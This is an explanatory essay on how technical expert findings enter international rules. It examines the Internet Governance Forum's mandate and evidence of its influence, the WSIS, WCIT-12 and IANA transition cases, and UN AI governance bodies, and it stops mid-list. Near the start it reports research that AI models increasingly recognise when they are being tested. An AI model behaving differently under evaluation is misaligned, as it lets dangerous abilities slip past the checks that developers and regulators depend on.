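# How technical safety findings reach binding international rules when experts and governments meet separately

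## What does it mean for governments and experts to deliberate apart?

Governments make international rules about a technology by negotiating with one another. They write treaties, regulations under those treaties, and many more non-binding declarations. Engineers, academics and company researchers hold most of the technical knowledge governments need. In some fields, these experts advise the negotiators under a fixed procedure or help them write the text. In others, the experts meet in an open forum that can discuss and report but not make decisions, and governments may use or ignore its output. The best-known such forum is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the UN has convened every year since 2006. Governments are now building similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI).

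In February 2026, for example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of research that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, reported that it had become more common for AI models to tell a test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Companies and regulators rely on tests before release to learn whether a model can do dangerous things, and a model that behaves differently under test may pass with those abilities undetected. The same month, governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, where the British government expected the report to be showcased. The summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not mention the report or models that recognise tests. On security, the governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy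 frameworks".

Ignorance probably doesn't explain why the declaration left out the finding. India's minister for information technology had written a foreword to the report. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated experts to their advisory panel, and all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration. The United States and China endorsed it too, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Perhaps the hosts wanted a text about access and development, or a delegation objected to anything on testing, or nobody proposed a sentence. We can't tell from the declaration, because no procedure required governments to take up the finding or to explain why they passed over it.

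### Binding texts, open forums and scientific assessments

The New Delhi Declaration is non-binding, so a government that disregards it breaks no law. A binding rule creates a legal duty for states or companies, usually through a treaty, an annex to a treaty or a regulation. Most UN General Assembly resolutions only make recommendations to states, although the Assembly can create UN bodies by resolution. Non-binding texts are still useful because governments agree on them faster and drafters of later treaties often borrow their wording.

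A multistakeholder meeting is open to companies, engineers, academics and civil society as well as governments. A non-decisional forum has a mandate to discuss and report but cannot adopt rules or bind anyone. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is both. The two terms are easy to confuse, but a forum can be one without the other. A conference of governments alone can be non-decisional, and some multistakeholder bodies take decisions, for instance on technical standards.

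A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts write for policymakers. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 79/325* (2025), which created a 40-member expert body usually called the UN AI Panel, calls for one such report a year and requires it to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio and colleagues likewise make no specific policy recommendations. Avoiding recommendations helps experts from rival countries sign the same document, but a finding such as "models can recognise tests" is a statement of fact that no government can adopt as a rule. Someone has to turn it into a rule, such as a duty on developers to check for test recognition and disclose the result, and then decide what counts as an adequate check. An assessment body with a non-prescriptive mandate is not allowed to do this, and no other body necessarily has the task.

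### How governments make a rule, and where experts can enter

An intergovernmental rule begins when one or more governments persuade the others that a subject deserves a place on the negotiating agenda. Experts have the most freedom at this stage because they can publish a warning without anyone's permission.

Governments then agree on a mandate, which fixes who will negotiate, about what, by when and on the basis of which documents. The choice of documents can matter a great deal to experts. In paragraph 8 of its resolution, the UN General Assembly instructed the chairs of the 2027 UN AI Dialogue, an annual meeting on AI governance, to hold consultations among governments on priority areas. The chairs must take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and "contributions from other stakeholders". The paragraph does not name the UN AI Panel's report, so governments could complete the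 consultations without reading the report. Its findings can still reach them through a summary, since the Panel presents the report at the Dialogue.

Drafting comes next. Delegations submit proposals, a chair merges them, and negotiators debate the result. The WSIS subcommittee that negotiated the internet chapter at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005 is a fair example. According to its report, it held seven full sessions in three days, received proposals from nine delegations and regional groups for a single section, and heard statements from stakeholders in nearly every session. For several paragraphs, however, negotiators worked out the consensus wording in informal consultations. Engineers who may speak in the full session but are excluded from the smaller group need a friendly delegation to propose wording on their behalf. Governments can also put experts on their own delegations, where they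 work under instructions.

If governments must adopt a treaty by consensus, one determined delegation can hold up a sentence however good the evidence behind it. A majority vote weakens that veto but may leave the most important states outside the agreement. Experts do little at this stage beyond answering factual questions, though an assessment that all sides accepted beforehand can make a factual objection harder to sustain. Each state then decides under its own law whether to ratify the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Ministries and legislators take evidence from national experts who may never have seen the negotiation.

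Many treaties put technical details such as lists of substances, thresholds and measurement methods in annexes, which parties can usually amend more easily than the treaty itself. Under opt-out adoption, a change to an annex binds every party that does not object by a deadline. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a single framework instrument for AI with annexes that governments would negotiate, and a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Experts may matter most in the annexes of an AI treaty. The UN AI Panel's first report warned that governments which wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to act, according to the United Nations' announcement of the report (2026). A testing method fixed in the main text of a treaty could be obsolete before enough states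 had ratified the treaty.

Enforcement, the last step, also depends on expertise. States report on their own conduct, inspectors or monitoring stations check some of it, and specialists judge whether a measurement shows a breach. Their findings can put the subject back on the agenda.

### Three places for experts

Experts can stand in three different relations to all this.

One arrangement is a separate forum, where people from many fields meet, argue and publish, and governments may attend. Anyone can raise an awkward subject, and no foreign ministry has to clear the wording. But no body is designated to receive the forum's conclusions, so they go no further unless governments take them up.

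Experts can also sit on an advisory body attached to the one that adopts the rule. The adopting body appoints the experts or recognises their work, asks them questions and puts their report on its agenda. Governments can still note the report and take no further action. The arrangement has much more force when decision-makers have a duty to respond, which requires them to adopt a recommendation, reject it with reasons or send it back. The New Delhi negotiators had no such duty.

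Experts are closest to a rule when they help draft it. They can propose wording, explain why a definition will fail in practice and see what governments concede, but they also come under pressure to make concessions themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence if their assessments are to be credible. Bringing experts into the drafting helps governments get politically attuned assessments but makes it harder for scientists to stay independent.

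One person can hold more than one of these positions. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, and two of the report's senior advisers sit on the Panel. In July 2026 the Panel in turn reported that models may understand when they are being tested (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A finding can therefore reach the people who adopt a rule through personal connections as well as official procedure. These informal channels can work quickly, but they depend on who holds which post.

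### The bargain that created the IGF

The separation of experts from decisions in internet governance goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments disagreed about who should oversee the internet. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a private non-profit in California, coordinated domain names and addresses under an agreement with the United States government. Many governments disliked one state having this role and wanted an intergovernmental arrangement. The United States, along with much of the industry and many engineers, wanted to keep governments from running the network. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, later recounted that internet governance was among the issues the Geneva phase could not resolve, and that it passed to Tunis.

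The resulting text, WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), partly supports each camp. In paragraph 55, governments recognised that existing arrangements "have worked effectively", with the private sector leading daily operations. In paragraph 68, they recognised that all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international internet governance. In paragraphs 69 to 71, they promised "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments carry out that role on an equal footing while leaving day-to-day technical matters alone. The Secretary-General was to start this process by the end of March 2006. The text did not settle who should be in charge. Governments also agreed to set up a new forum for discussion.

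Paragraph 72 gives that forum, the IGF, a mandate of twelve tasks. Most involve conversation, such as discussing public policy issues, helping bodies with different remits talk to each other, exchanging good practice with full use of academic and technical expertise, and publishing the proceedings. A few relate to decisions made elsewhere. The IGF is to "interface with" intergovernmental organisations on matters within their purview, and to identify emerging issues, bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the public "and, where appropriate, make recommendations".

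Under paragraph 77, the IGF has no oversight function, does not replace any existing institution and takes no part in the technical operation of the internet. The governments called it a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

The two paragraphs are compatible, because a recommendation is by definition non-binding and so a non-binding forum can issue one. But the WSIS governments did not specify who judges when a recommendation is appropriate, how the participants would adopt it, which organisation would receive it or how that organisation would have to respond. Paragraph 75 provides for the Secretary-General to report periodically to governments on the operation of the forum, but the text has no similar provision for reporting the forum's conclusions.

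Governments deliberately left the forum without the power to decide. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* traces this choice to the preparations for Tunis, when a working group set up by the Secretary-General kept the idea of an open forum separate from proposals for new oversight bodies. By its account, the limits in paragraph 77 were meant to protect the institutions already in charge and to keep the forum open by sparing it the burdens of coercive decision-making. The wording of paragraph 77 directly supports the protective purpose. The argument about openness depends on how people behave, but it is plausible because delegates speak more freely when nothing they say can later bind their governments. However, they can also go home without having answered anything.

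### Four stages of influence

A forum without decision-making power may affect what governments do more than a body with a formal right to advise them. We can compare their influence at the same four stages: attention, wording, obligation and compliance.

A finding has reached *attention* when governments discuss it. The UN AI Panel presented its first report to the UN AI Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries at the meeting (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026), but knowing about a finding does not commit a government to do anything about it.

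*Wording* means that the finding enters a non-binding text. In its working definition, the working group that prepared the Tunis negotiations described internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, rules and programmes by governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". The WSIS governments took note of the group's report in paragraph 33 and set out a working definition in those terms in paragraph 34.

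The protection of the ozone layer illustrates the other two. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy stratospheric ozone. The finding led to *obligation*, a binding rule, when governments accepted a legal duty under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production and use of the gases. *Compliance*, a change in behaviour, followed as countries phased out almost all production.

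The stages need not follow in order. A company may change its testing because of a published paper when no rule is planned, and states may sign a treaty and then neglect it. Each stage also requires different evidence. Minutes and speeches can establish attention, a comparison of drafts can establish wording, and establishing compliance requires data on what states or companies did. Even a close match between an expert report and a later rule does not prove influence, because the negotiators may have got the idea elsewhere or intended to adopt the rule anyway. The evidence is stronger when a draft changed after the experts reported, or when the drafters have explained where a sentence came from.

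## What has the Internet Governance Forum changed?

The IGF cannot adopt anything, and its supporters rarely claim that it has put a clause into a treaty. They make what is still a large claim for such a meeting, that people who met there went home and built networks, changed licensing rules or wrote better laws.

*Net Effects*, a study of the forum's influence by Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues (2024), counted 9,279 participants from 178 countries at the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, and 162 national, regional and youth forums that follow its format. These figures show that the forum is popular, but not that any regulator or network operator acted differently afterwards.

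### Why talk without decisions might work

People who attend the IGF say they talk more openly when nothing they say is binding. One participant from the technical community in Asia told Caeiro and colleagues that "people can speak freely because we're not trying to negotiate a document", and that government and industry representatives hedge less as a result. An official described trying out ideas on people at the forum before drafting formal recommendations. A Microsoft employee learned more about Mexican policy from a fifteen-minute conversation with a senator on a staircase than from the event they had both just left.

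Companies value the same freedom. A private-sector interviewee from Latin America called the forum a good "containment box", where firms can discuss subjects such as content moderation and data flows before regulators address them.

The IGF also saves staff and travel for countries with small foreign ministries, which cannot send people to every body that discusses the internet, because one meeting covers most subjects. Their delegates can then take ideas to a national forum, where ministries meet local engineers and campaigners. In Uganda, according to one interviewee, the ministry preparing the country's computer-crime laws in 2009 and 2010 presented them at the national IGF and collected comments. Bitange Ndemo, a Kenyan ambassador, said at the 2025 forum that consultation had been painful at first but later made policies easier to carry out, according to Digital Watch's *Internet Governance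 Forum marks 20 years of reshaping global digital policy*.

There is little reason to doubt these people about how candid they were, but their accounts are weaker evidence of why a minister or regulator acted months later.

### The talking-shop criticism

The oldest complaint about the IGF is that it does not use its powers. Its Tunis mandate allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate", but Jeremy Malcolm, an Australian lawyer, argued in *Multi-Stakeholder Governance and the Internet Governance Forum* (2008) that the organisers had never built a procedure for agreeing on them. He wanted governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in a structured way and issue non-binding recommendations.

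In 2012 a working group of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental body that follows up the WSIS summits, asked for more tangible results from the Internet Governance Forum. It proposed that organisers set policy questions before each meeting and afterwards publish messages recording where opinions converged and diverged. The compromise was clever because participants can record a disagreement without having to resolve it. The forum's secretariat was still drawing on the group's recommendations when it prepared the 2025 meeting.

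Seven years later the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, in *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), criticised the forum's lack of actionable outcomes and the limited participation of government and business representatives, especially from small and developing countries. One of its proposals was an "IGF Plus" with a policy incubator, which would look for gaps in existing rules and develop proposals to fill them. The incubator would then pass these proposals to bodies with the power to adopt them, providing the kind of channel that the Tunis text left out.

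In *Where Is the Governance in Internet Governance?* (2013), Michel van Eeten and Milton Mueller criticised scholars for concentrating on a few international institutions, including the IGF, when much of the governing happened elsewhere. For example, an internet provider that decides what to do about infected computers on its network governs the internet in a way that a panel discussion on cybersecurity does not.

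The IGF's defenders reply that its lack of "teeth" makes it valuable, since people would start hedging again once they had a text to negotiate. That is a good argument against turning the forum into a negotiation, but others could still be asked to respond to it. A ministry, for example, could have a duty to answer a published summary without any change to how people talk in the room. Even Caeiro and colleagues, who strongly support the IGF, write that other institutions too often fail to examine its outcomes properly.

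The critics' case is also incomplete, because they argue mostly from the forum's structure, and a government may listen to the forum even when it has no duty to.

### How Net Effects looked for influence

The DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, carried out the Net Effects study between October 2023 and February 2024 for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It wanted to inform the UN's decision, due in 2025, on whether to renew the IGF's mandate. The researchers interviewed 48 people in 44 interviews, 58 percent of them from the Global South, and used software to search 1,548 documents totalling about 12 million words. They called an effect direct if they found strong evidence that the forum had influenced a policy outcome, and indirect if the forum had contributed along with other causes.

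The interviewees had attended at least two IGFs or spent several years in internet governance leadership, and the team gave priority to people with leading roles. The team conducted 29 of the interviews at the Kyoto forum. Two interviewees worked for the IGF secretariat, and four had ties to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access and standards. No interviewee is listed as a telecoms regulator, a member of parliament or the operator of an African exchange point, although the study's main claims concern what such people did. The list also includes nobody who had tried the forum and given up on it.

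The questionnaire asked for "success stories" and for one thing the IGF could do better, but it did not ask about subjects the forum had discussed for years without result. Of the interviewees, 93 percent supported renewing the mandate, and 70 percent agreed that they could think of a useful policy impact in their region or group. The questionnaire's examples of impact included access to knowledge and training, so an interviewee could agree without having any law in mind.

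The documents are less independent of the interviews than the counts make them appear, because most were workshop proposals and transcripts from the IGF, and the total includes the 44 interviews. Searching them is a sound way to learn what people at the forum talked about, but it cannot establish whether a regulator elsewhere was paying attention.

The researchers say they set out to document how the IGF had generated "a positive impact". One of them, Chris Buckridge, also co-chaired the strategy working group of the forum's advisory body. Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) thank the group's co-chairs for 2023 to 2026 by name in *Beyond permanence*. Because the researchers looked for successes, their findings cannot show how often the forum succeeds. The findings can still be true, and insiders often know best where to look.

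### Internet exchange points in Africa

The study's best-known claim is about internet exchange points, where local networks hand traffic directly to one another. Without one, a message between two people in the same African city may travel through Europe and back, which is slow and expensive. Caeiro and colleagues report that Africa had barely 12 working exchanges in 2007 and 53 in 2023, and they call the IGF "a key driver" of the increase.

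The influence reportedly passed from the global forum to regional and then national ones. Sessions at the global forum from 2007 explained why internet exchanges mattered. From 2012 the African regional forums turned to funding, and one regional organiser used the IGF process to win a grant. National forums then brought together regulators and rival network operators. This account is plausible because an exchange needs at least three operators to cooperate, and competitors may prefer to meet on neutral ground.

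The starting figure of 12 is one Internet Society interviewee's recollection of how many exchanges had been "functioning, responsive". The society promotes exchange points and has funded the IGF since it began, according to its *Making the Most of the Internet Governance Forum* (2026). The study elsewhere describes the growth as fivefold, although 12 to 53 is closer to four and a half times. A firmer series in the same study also shows real growth, from 19 exchanges in 2010 to 46 a decade later.

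The cause is much harder to identify. Johannesburg had an exchange in 1996, ten years before the first IGF. The African Union ran its own programme to set up exchanges, and Luxembourg and an EU-Africa infrastructure fund paid for such work. New undersea cables reached East Africa from 2009, and as more Africans came online there was more local traffic to exchange. Caeiro and colleagues mention the donors but treat their money as a result of the IGF process, without asking whether the donors would have paid anyway.

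It would have helped to check whether countries that held a national IGF early on got an exchange sooner than similar countries that did not. This comparison would have been simple, since exchanges existed in 36 African countries by 2023 and the researchers also had a list of national forums.

ICANN and the Internet Society's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025) also links the exchanges to the IGF, but more cautiously. Its main example of the benefits is Kenya, where an exchange cut the delay on local traffic from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 and saved providers nearly $1.5 million a year. But Kenyan providers opened that exchange in 2000, before the IGF existed. The IGF may have helped others copy it.

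ICANN and the Internet Society wrote that recommendations and relationships from the forum had "contributed to the expansion" of exchanges. InternetNZ's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, a summary by the organisation that runs New Zealand's domain names, repeated the claim in a stronger form: "This growth came from sharing ideas at IGF sessions."

The global forum clearly paid attention to exchanges, which its official summaries mentioned in eight of the nine years from 2008 to 2016. Behaviour also changed, and the meetings probably helped some of the people responsible find one another. The evidence for new binding rules is the weakest. Caeiro and colleagues report that national discussions led to new laws and clearer licensing rules for exchanges, but they do not name a law.

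### Licences for community networks

A community network is a local internet service that residents own and run, usually where commercial providers see no profit. Such networks often need a licence or access to radio spectrum, and rules written for large companies can make both unaffordable. Caeiro and colleagues credit the IGF with helping to change these rules in several countries, and say Argentina, Bolivia, Mexico and Kenya have introduced a suitable licence. Because a licence is a binding national rule, the IGF would have had influence at the stage of obligation.

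They give most of the credit to a dynamic coalition, a voluntary group that works under the IGF between annual meetings. The coalition grew out of discussions at the 2015 forum. Canadian and Swedish aid funders supported the early work, and two campaigning organisations, the Association for Progressive Communications and Rhizomatica, led much of it.

An interviewee from the Internet Society recalled seven or eight Latin American governments that had passed helpful rules. A 2018 survey, also by the Internet Society, found seven. The survey is reasonable evidence that the rules exist, but a list of rules doesn't show why governments adopted them.

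Mexico's 2014 telecommunications law provided for concessions to community and indigenous operators before the coalition existed. Community networks had been on the IGF's agenda since 2008, so earlier discussions there could have played a part, but Mexican campaigners and legislators are a more likely explanation. Argentina's regulator spoke at the 2018 forum about its own support for rural networks, so in that case forum participants may have been learning from the regulator.

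The evidence from Brazil is much better. When its telecoms regulator, Anatel, recognised community networks in 2020, its announcement cited the *Community Network Manual*, an official product of the coalition. Few claims about the IGF's influence are backed by a decision-maker naming the source. The citation shows that a text from the forum reached a regulator and was thought worth quoting, though not whether Anatel would have acted without it.

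The manual also complicates the argument for discussion without outcomes. The most traceable influence in the study came from the manual's specific written advice, which the coalition published with a Brazilian university and ITU. Candid conversation may have helped its writers, but Anatel needed a written document that it could cite.

The IGF may also have influenced an intergovernmental text. In 2022 an ITU development conference adopted a resolution on digital divides that refers to "complementary access networks and solutions", which ICANN and the Internet Society read as support for community networks. If the IGF's work contributed, its influence got as far as the resolution's wording. The two organizations do not compare drafts or identify the delegation that proposed the phrase.

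### Laws on online harms

Caeiro and colleagues are less consistent about harmful content online. They class it as an indirect effect of the forum, but write in their summary that discussions there "directly influenced" digital legislation.

The main example is a Brazilian bill against disinformation. Several Brazilian members of parliament attended the 2019 forum in Berlin, and one of them wrote the bill the following year. The account comes from one civil society interviewee, who talked to the legislators in Berlin and later attended their first drafting meetings. It is useful testimony about how the legislators found experts to consult.

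The study does not establish that the Berlin forum gave the bill's drafters the idea. Disinformation on messaging apps had been a national scandal since Brazil's 2018 election, and Congress had opened an inquiry in September 2019, two months before the forum met. The forum may have affected how the drafters consulted people and perhaps some of their wording. But the bill, which passed the Senate in 2020, was still not law when the study appeared in March 2024, so it had created no obligation that the forum could have influenced.

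An interviewee from Microsoft credited the Berlin meeting with shaping how the Christchurch Call developed. The Call is a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies against terrorist content, which New Zealand and France launched in May 2019, six months before Berlin. The Berlin discussions therefore came too late to affect the founding text, but they could have affected how participants organised themselves afterwards.

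The two best-known laws in this field seem to have influenced the forum rather than the reverse. The study's text analysis found that by 2022 and 2023, participants in sessions on disinformation were often discussing the EU's Digital Services Act or Britain's Online Safety Act, which governments had already drafted. Prompt discussion of new legislation is useful to the people it affects, but it doesn't show that the forum shaped the legislation.

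Caeiro and colleagues give one sentence to the claim that comes nearest to treaty law, an interviewee's statement that child-rights groups had used the IGF to prepare for General Comment No. 25. A UN committee adopted the comment in 2021 to explain how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. The convention is binding, and the committee's comments are influential guidance on what it requires. Caeiro and colleagues did not attempt a careful study of the drafts, which could show whether anything from the forum survived into the text.

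Influence can also have results that the people who sought it did not want. A forum working group spent years on online violence against women. One civil society interviewee thought its work had made platforms and governments take the problem more seriously, but worried that it had also encouraged well-meant laws that were problematic in practice. Experts who have no place in the drafting cannot correct a government that uses their findings badly.

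### What other studies add

ICANN and the Internet Society published their report six months before the UN was due to decide on the forum's future. The Internet Society's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* says the organisation was "pushing for a permanent mandate". The report has no section on method. For each subject, it describes a problem, lists related IGF activity and describes what happened later, mostly without showing how the activity led to the later events. The report acknowledges that the forum's effects are hard to trace because people act on its ideas elsewhere. The table below applies the stages of influence to some of the report's other examples.

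| Subject | Activity at the IGF or its regional forums | Later development | Furthest stage with evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure routing of traffic | Sessions on a voluntary code for network operators, and a mention in a 2019 report | The code grew from nine operators to more than 1,000 participants | Attention |
| Domain names in non-Latin scripts | Sessions from 2007 and a coalition that first met in 2018 | About 4.4 million registrations | Attention |
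| Encryption | Repeated sessions and a 2023 statement by campaigners | No change in law or practice named | Attention |
| Caribbean internet policy | A regional forum that first met in 2005, before the global IGF | A regional policy framework in 2009, with later updates | Wording |
| Members of parliament | Meetings from 2019 and a formal programme from 2023 | Joint declarations in 2021, 2023 and 2024 | Wording |

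ICANN and the Internet Society report that 93 percent of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ke) had adopted DNSSEC by April 2025, and they list years of IGF sessions on the subject. DNSSEC is a set of standards that helps to prevent forged answers when a computer looks up a web address. Only 66 percent of country domains had adopted DNSSEC. ICANN's contracts require the operators of newer generic domains to use it, but don't require this of country domains. Everyone could attend the same IGF sessions, but adoption was close to complete only where most operators had a contractual duty. Some country operators have less money and fewer staff, so the duty may not explain the whole difference, but it explains the 93 percent better than the sessions do.

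*Internet Governance Forum*, an earlier DiploFoundation study by Paque, Milovanović and colleagues, dates from the forum's fourth year. The researchers surveyed more than 200 people in 81 countries and added interviews and statistical analysis. AT&T and the communications ministry of Egypt, which hosted the 2009 meeting, were partners in the work. Paque and colleagues warned that it was too soon for firm conclusions. Like Caeiro and colleagues fourteen years later, they relied on the internet governance community to judge its own forum.

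Academics with less at stake have mostly studied the forum's participants and discussions. Elena Pavan mapped the connections between people and organisations around the forum in *Frames and Connections in the Governance of Global Communications* (2012). Derrick Cogburn (2020) used text mining to follow the subjects in twelve years of IGF transcripts. This sort of work can't establish whether the forum influenced a rule. To do that, a researcher would have to start from the rule, work backwards through its drafts and interview the officials who wrote it, including those who had never heard of the IGF.

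### A permanent forum with no guaranteed reply

The UN concluded its twenty-year review of the WSIS summits by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Paragraph 99 of the resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), made the IGF a permanent UN forum, so governments no longer have to decide every five or ten years whether to continue it.

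Paragraph 100 addresses the criticism that nobody is required to consider the IGF's outcomes. The Assembly called on the IGF to report the outcomes of its meetings to relevant UN bodies. It also called on those bodies, including the Commission on Science and Technology for Development and a group that coordinates UN agencies' digital work, to "take Internet Governance Forum outcomes into account". ITU, which runs the coordinating group's secretariat, lists the paragraph among the group's mandates.

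This is more than the Tunis text offered, because the forum's conclusions now have named recipients. But a UN body that receives an outcome has no duty to respond. Paragraph 100 sets no deadline and requires no report on what the recipients did. The Assembly was stricter in paragraph 67 of the same resolution, where it asked for a task force on digital finance to produce concrete recommendations and report to the Commission in 2027.

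It also does not mention national regulators or parliaments, which made most of the decisions that Caeiro and colleagues credit to the IGF. Governments sit on the Commission, so an outcome could reach them there. In 2027 they will also review the UN's Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, drawing on contributions from the IGF and others.

A lack of money may limit what the forum can do with its new status. The Assembly promised the forum's secretariat stable staffing and resources "in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures", and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. But according to the United Nations, he had proposed cutting the UN's 2026 budget by 15 percent and its posts by 19 percent.

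Supporters have spent much of 2026 discussing how to get the IGF's work used. In CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, published in July, Anriette Esterhuysen and Concettina Cassa called for more timely outputs and stronger links to policymaking, while keeping the forum free of negotiation. The first annual meeting since the Assembly's decision opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026*. UN bodies will have no annual outcome to take into account under the new arrangement until the results of that meeting are reported.

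## Did experts have influence when governments took binding decisions about the internet?

The successes people credit to the IGF mostly concern national rules and voluntary commitments. Governments have also taken larger decisions about the internet since 2004, and experts tried to influence those decisions by other routes. They served on a UN working group and on national delegations, wrote a plan a government had asked for, set up a private commission and sent letters. In five cases there are enough documents to compare what the experts wanted with what governments adopted, though only two of the five ended in a treaty.

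### A working group reports to a summit, 2004–2005

Governments failed to agree on internet governance at the Geneva summit in 2003, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up the Working Group on Internet Governance to prepare for the Tunis negotiations. The group had to define internet governance, identify the policy issues and describe the roles of governments, companies and civil society. Half of its 40 members came from governments and half from business, civil society and the technical community. They took part as individuals and as equals, and met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005.

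*The Working Group on Internet Governance* (Drake, 2016) collected members' recollections ten years later. Nitin Desai, who chaired the group, wrote that the engineers were used to a rough consensus that ignored extreme views, while diplomats let a single dissenter hold up an agreement. He thought the group worked because every member had to help draft the compromises, so nobody could just state a position loudly and leave others to resolve the disagreement.

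The WSIS governments in Tunis adopted word for word the definition of internet governance that the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had proposed. They also took much of the IGF's mandate from the group's list of functions for a new forum, with some changes. The group wanted the forum to bring emerging issues to the attention of the right bodies "and make recommendations", and governments inserted "where appropriate". The group also wanted the forum to propose action on issues that nobody else was dealing with, but the Tunis text only lets it "discuss" them. These 2005 edits by governments are part of what critics object to when they complain that the IGF recommends so little.

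Another borrowed passage is relevant to the growth of internet exchange points in Africa. The working group encouraged donors to take note of the need to fund exchange points, and in Tunis governments recommended that donors consider that need. This was before the IGF first met, so the summit is another possible cause of the funding that Caeiro and colleagues attribute to the forum.

The group had much less success with oversight, the question that had originally divided governments. Its members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in international internet governance, but they could not agree on what should replace American oversight. They sent the summit four models, three with a new council led by governments and one with no new oversight body, and governments adopted none of them. Shortly before the report came out, the United States had said it would not surrender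 control of the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains, according to CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*.

The identical wording is very strong evidence that the group had influence, though the definition reached only a non-binding text. Governments could also accept it easily because it obliged nobody to do anything. Half the group's members came from governments, so some of the negotiation had in effect already taken place inside it. Drake, who was a member, believes that a group of governments alone would probably have deadlocked. His claim is plausible, although ICANN and the Internet Society, which both had an interest in open processes, helped to pay for his book. Officials had sometimes ejected non-governmental participants from meeting rooms during the first phase of the summit, but the second phase was more open.

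### The Dubai treaty conference, 2012

In December 2012, ITU members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries exchange telephone and other traffic. Some governments wanted to extend it to the internet. The Internet Society and many network engineers argued that a telecommunications treaty was the wrong instrument for a network that runs on voluntary standards and private contracts. They made this argument in public campaigns, at the IGF in Baku a month earlier, and in Dubai, where the Society could attend but not vote. Other engineers and company staff sat on national delegations.

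Only governments made the decision at the Dubai conference, and they were divided. ITU's closing statement, *Conference concludes in Dubai*, counts 151 member states present, 1,275 proposals and 89 signatures. Other accounts differ because they use different totals. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote on Internet Governance Resolution* (2012) reports that 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed, which leaves 55 that did not. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment company Cisco, compare the 89 with all 151 states that attended. Net Effects reports that the United States and 55 other nations walked out or refused to sign, which counts the United States twice because it is one of the 55.

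Some of the 55 states that did not sign might still do so later. The conference chairman said that they needed to hold consultations first, according to Khalil (2012), who covered the meeting for the news agency AFP. The non-signatories included Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia as well as the EU and Japan, and they could continue to apply the 1988 rules.

By the end, negotiators had removed much of what the engineers objected to. The revised treaty states that it does not address the content of telecommunications, and the main passage about the internet went into a non-binding resolution. However, articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages stayed in the treaty. CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints, More Work to Be Done* (2012) reports that the contentious points had been "significantly watered down" but that the dissenting countries wanted nothing about the internet at all. The treaty's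 scope was also disputed. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)* explains that the treaty kept its old definition of telecommunication, which some people read as covering online communications. The talks broke down over a vote on countries' right of access to networks, an issue that had little to do with engineering.

It is hard to say how much the experts contributed to this result. Their position matched that of the United States and most European governments, which had their own commercial and political reasons to oppose a larger role for ITU. Expert arguments may have helped those governments hold out or win over others, but they did not persuade the 89.

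### The end of American oversight, 2014–2016

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the central records of domain names, network addresses and the codes that internet protocols use. ICANN began doing this work in 2000 under contracts with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. When ICANN wanted to change the root zone, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and then authorised the change. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) calls this role "limited and clerical", but it was part of what governments had disputed in Tunis.

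On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up the role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure, satisfy the customers of the IANA functions and keep the internet open. NTIA also said that it would reject any plan to replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. That condition excluded three of the four models from 2005.

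Engineers, registry staff, lawyers, campaigners and officials then wrote the plan. A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities asked the users of each IANA function for a proposal by 15 January 2015, and it reproduced the three answers without changing their substance. In the *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* of July 2015, the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group describes how they were written:

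- The engineers who set protocol standards were satisfied with the existing arrangement and proposed to keep it.
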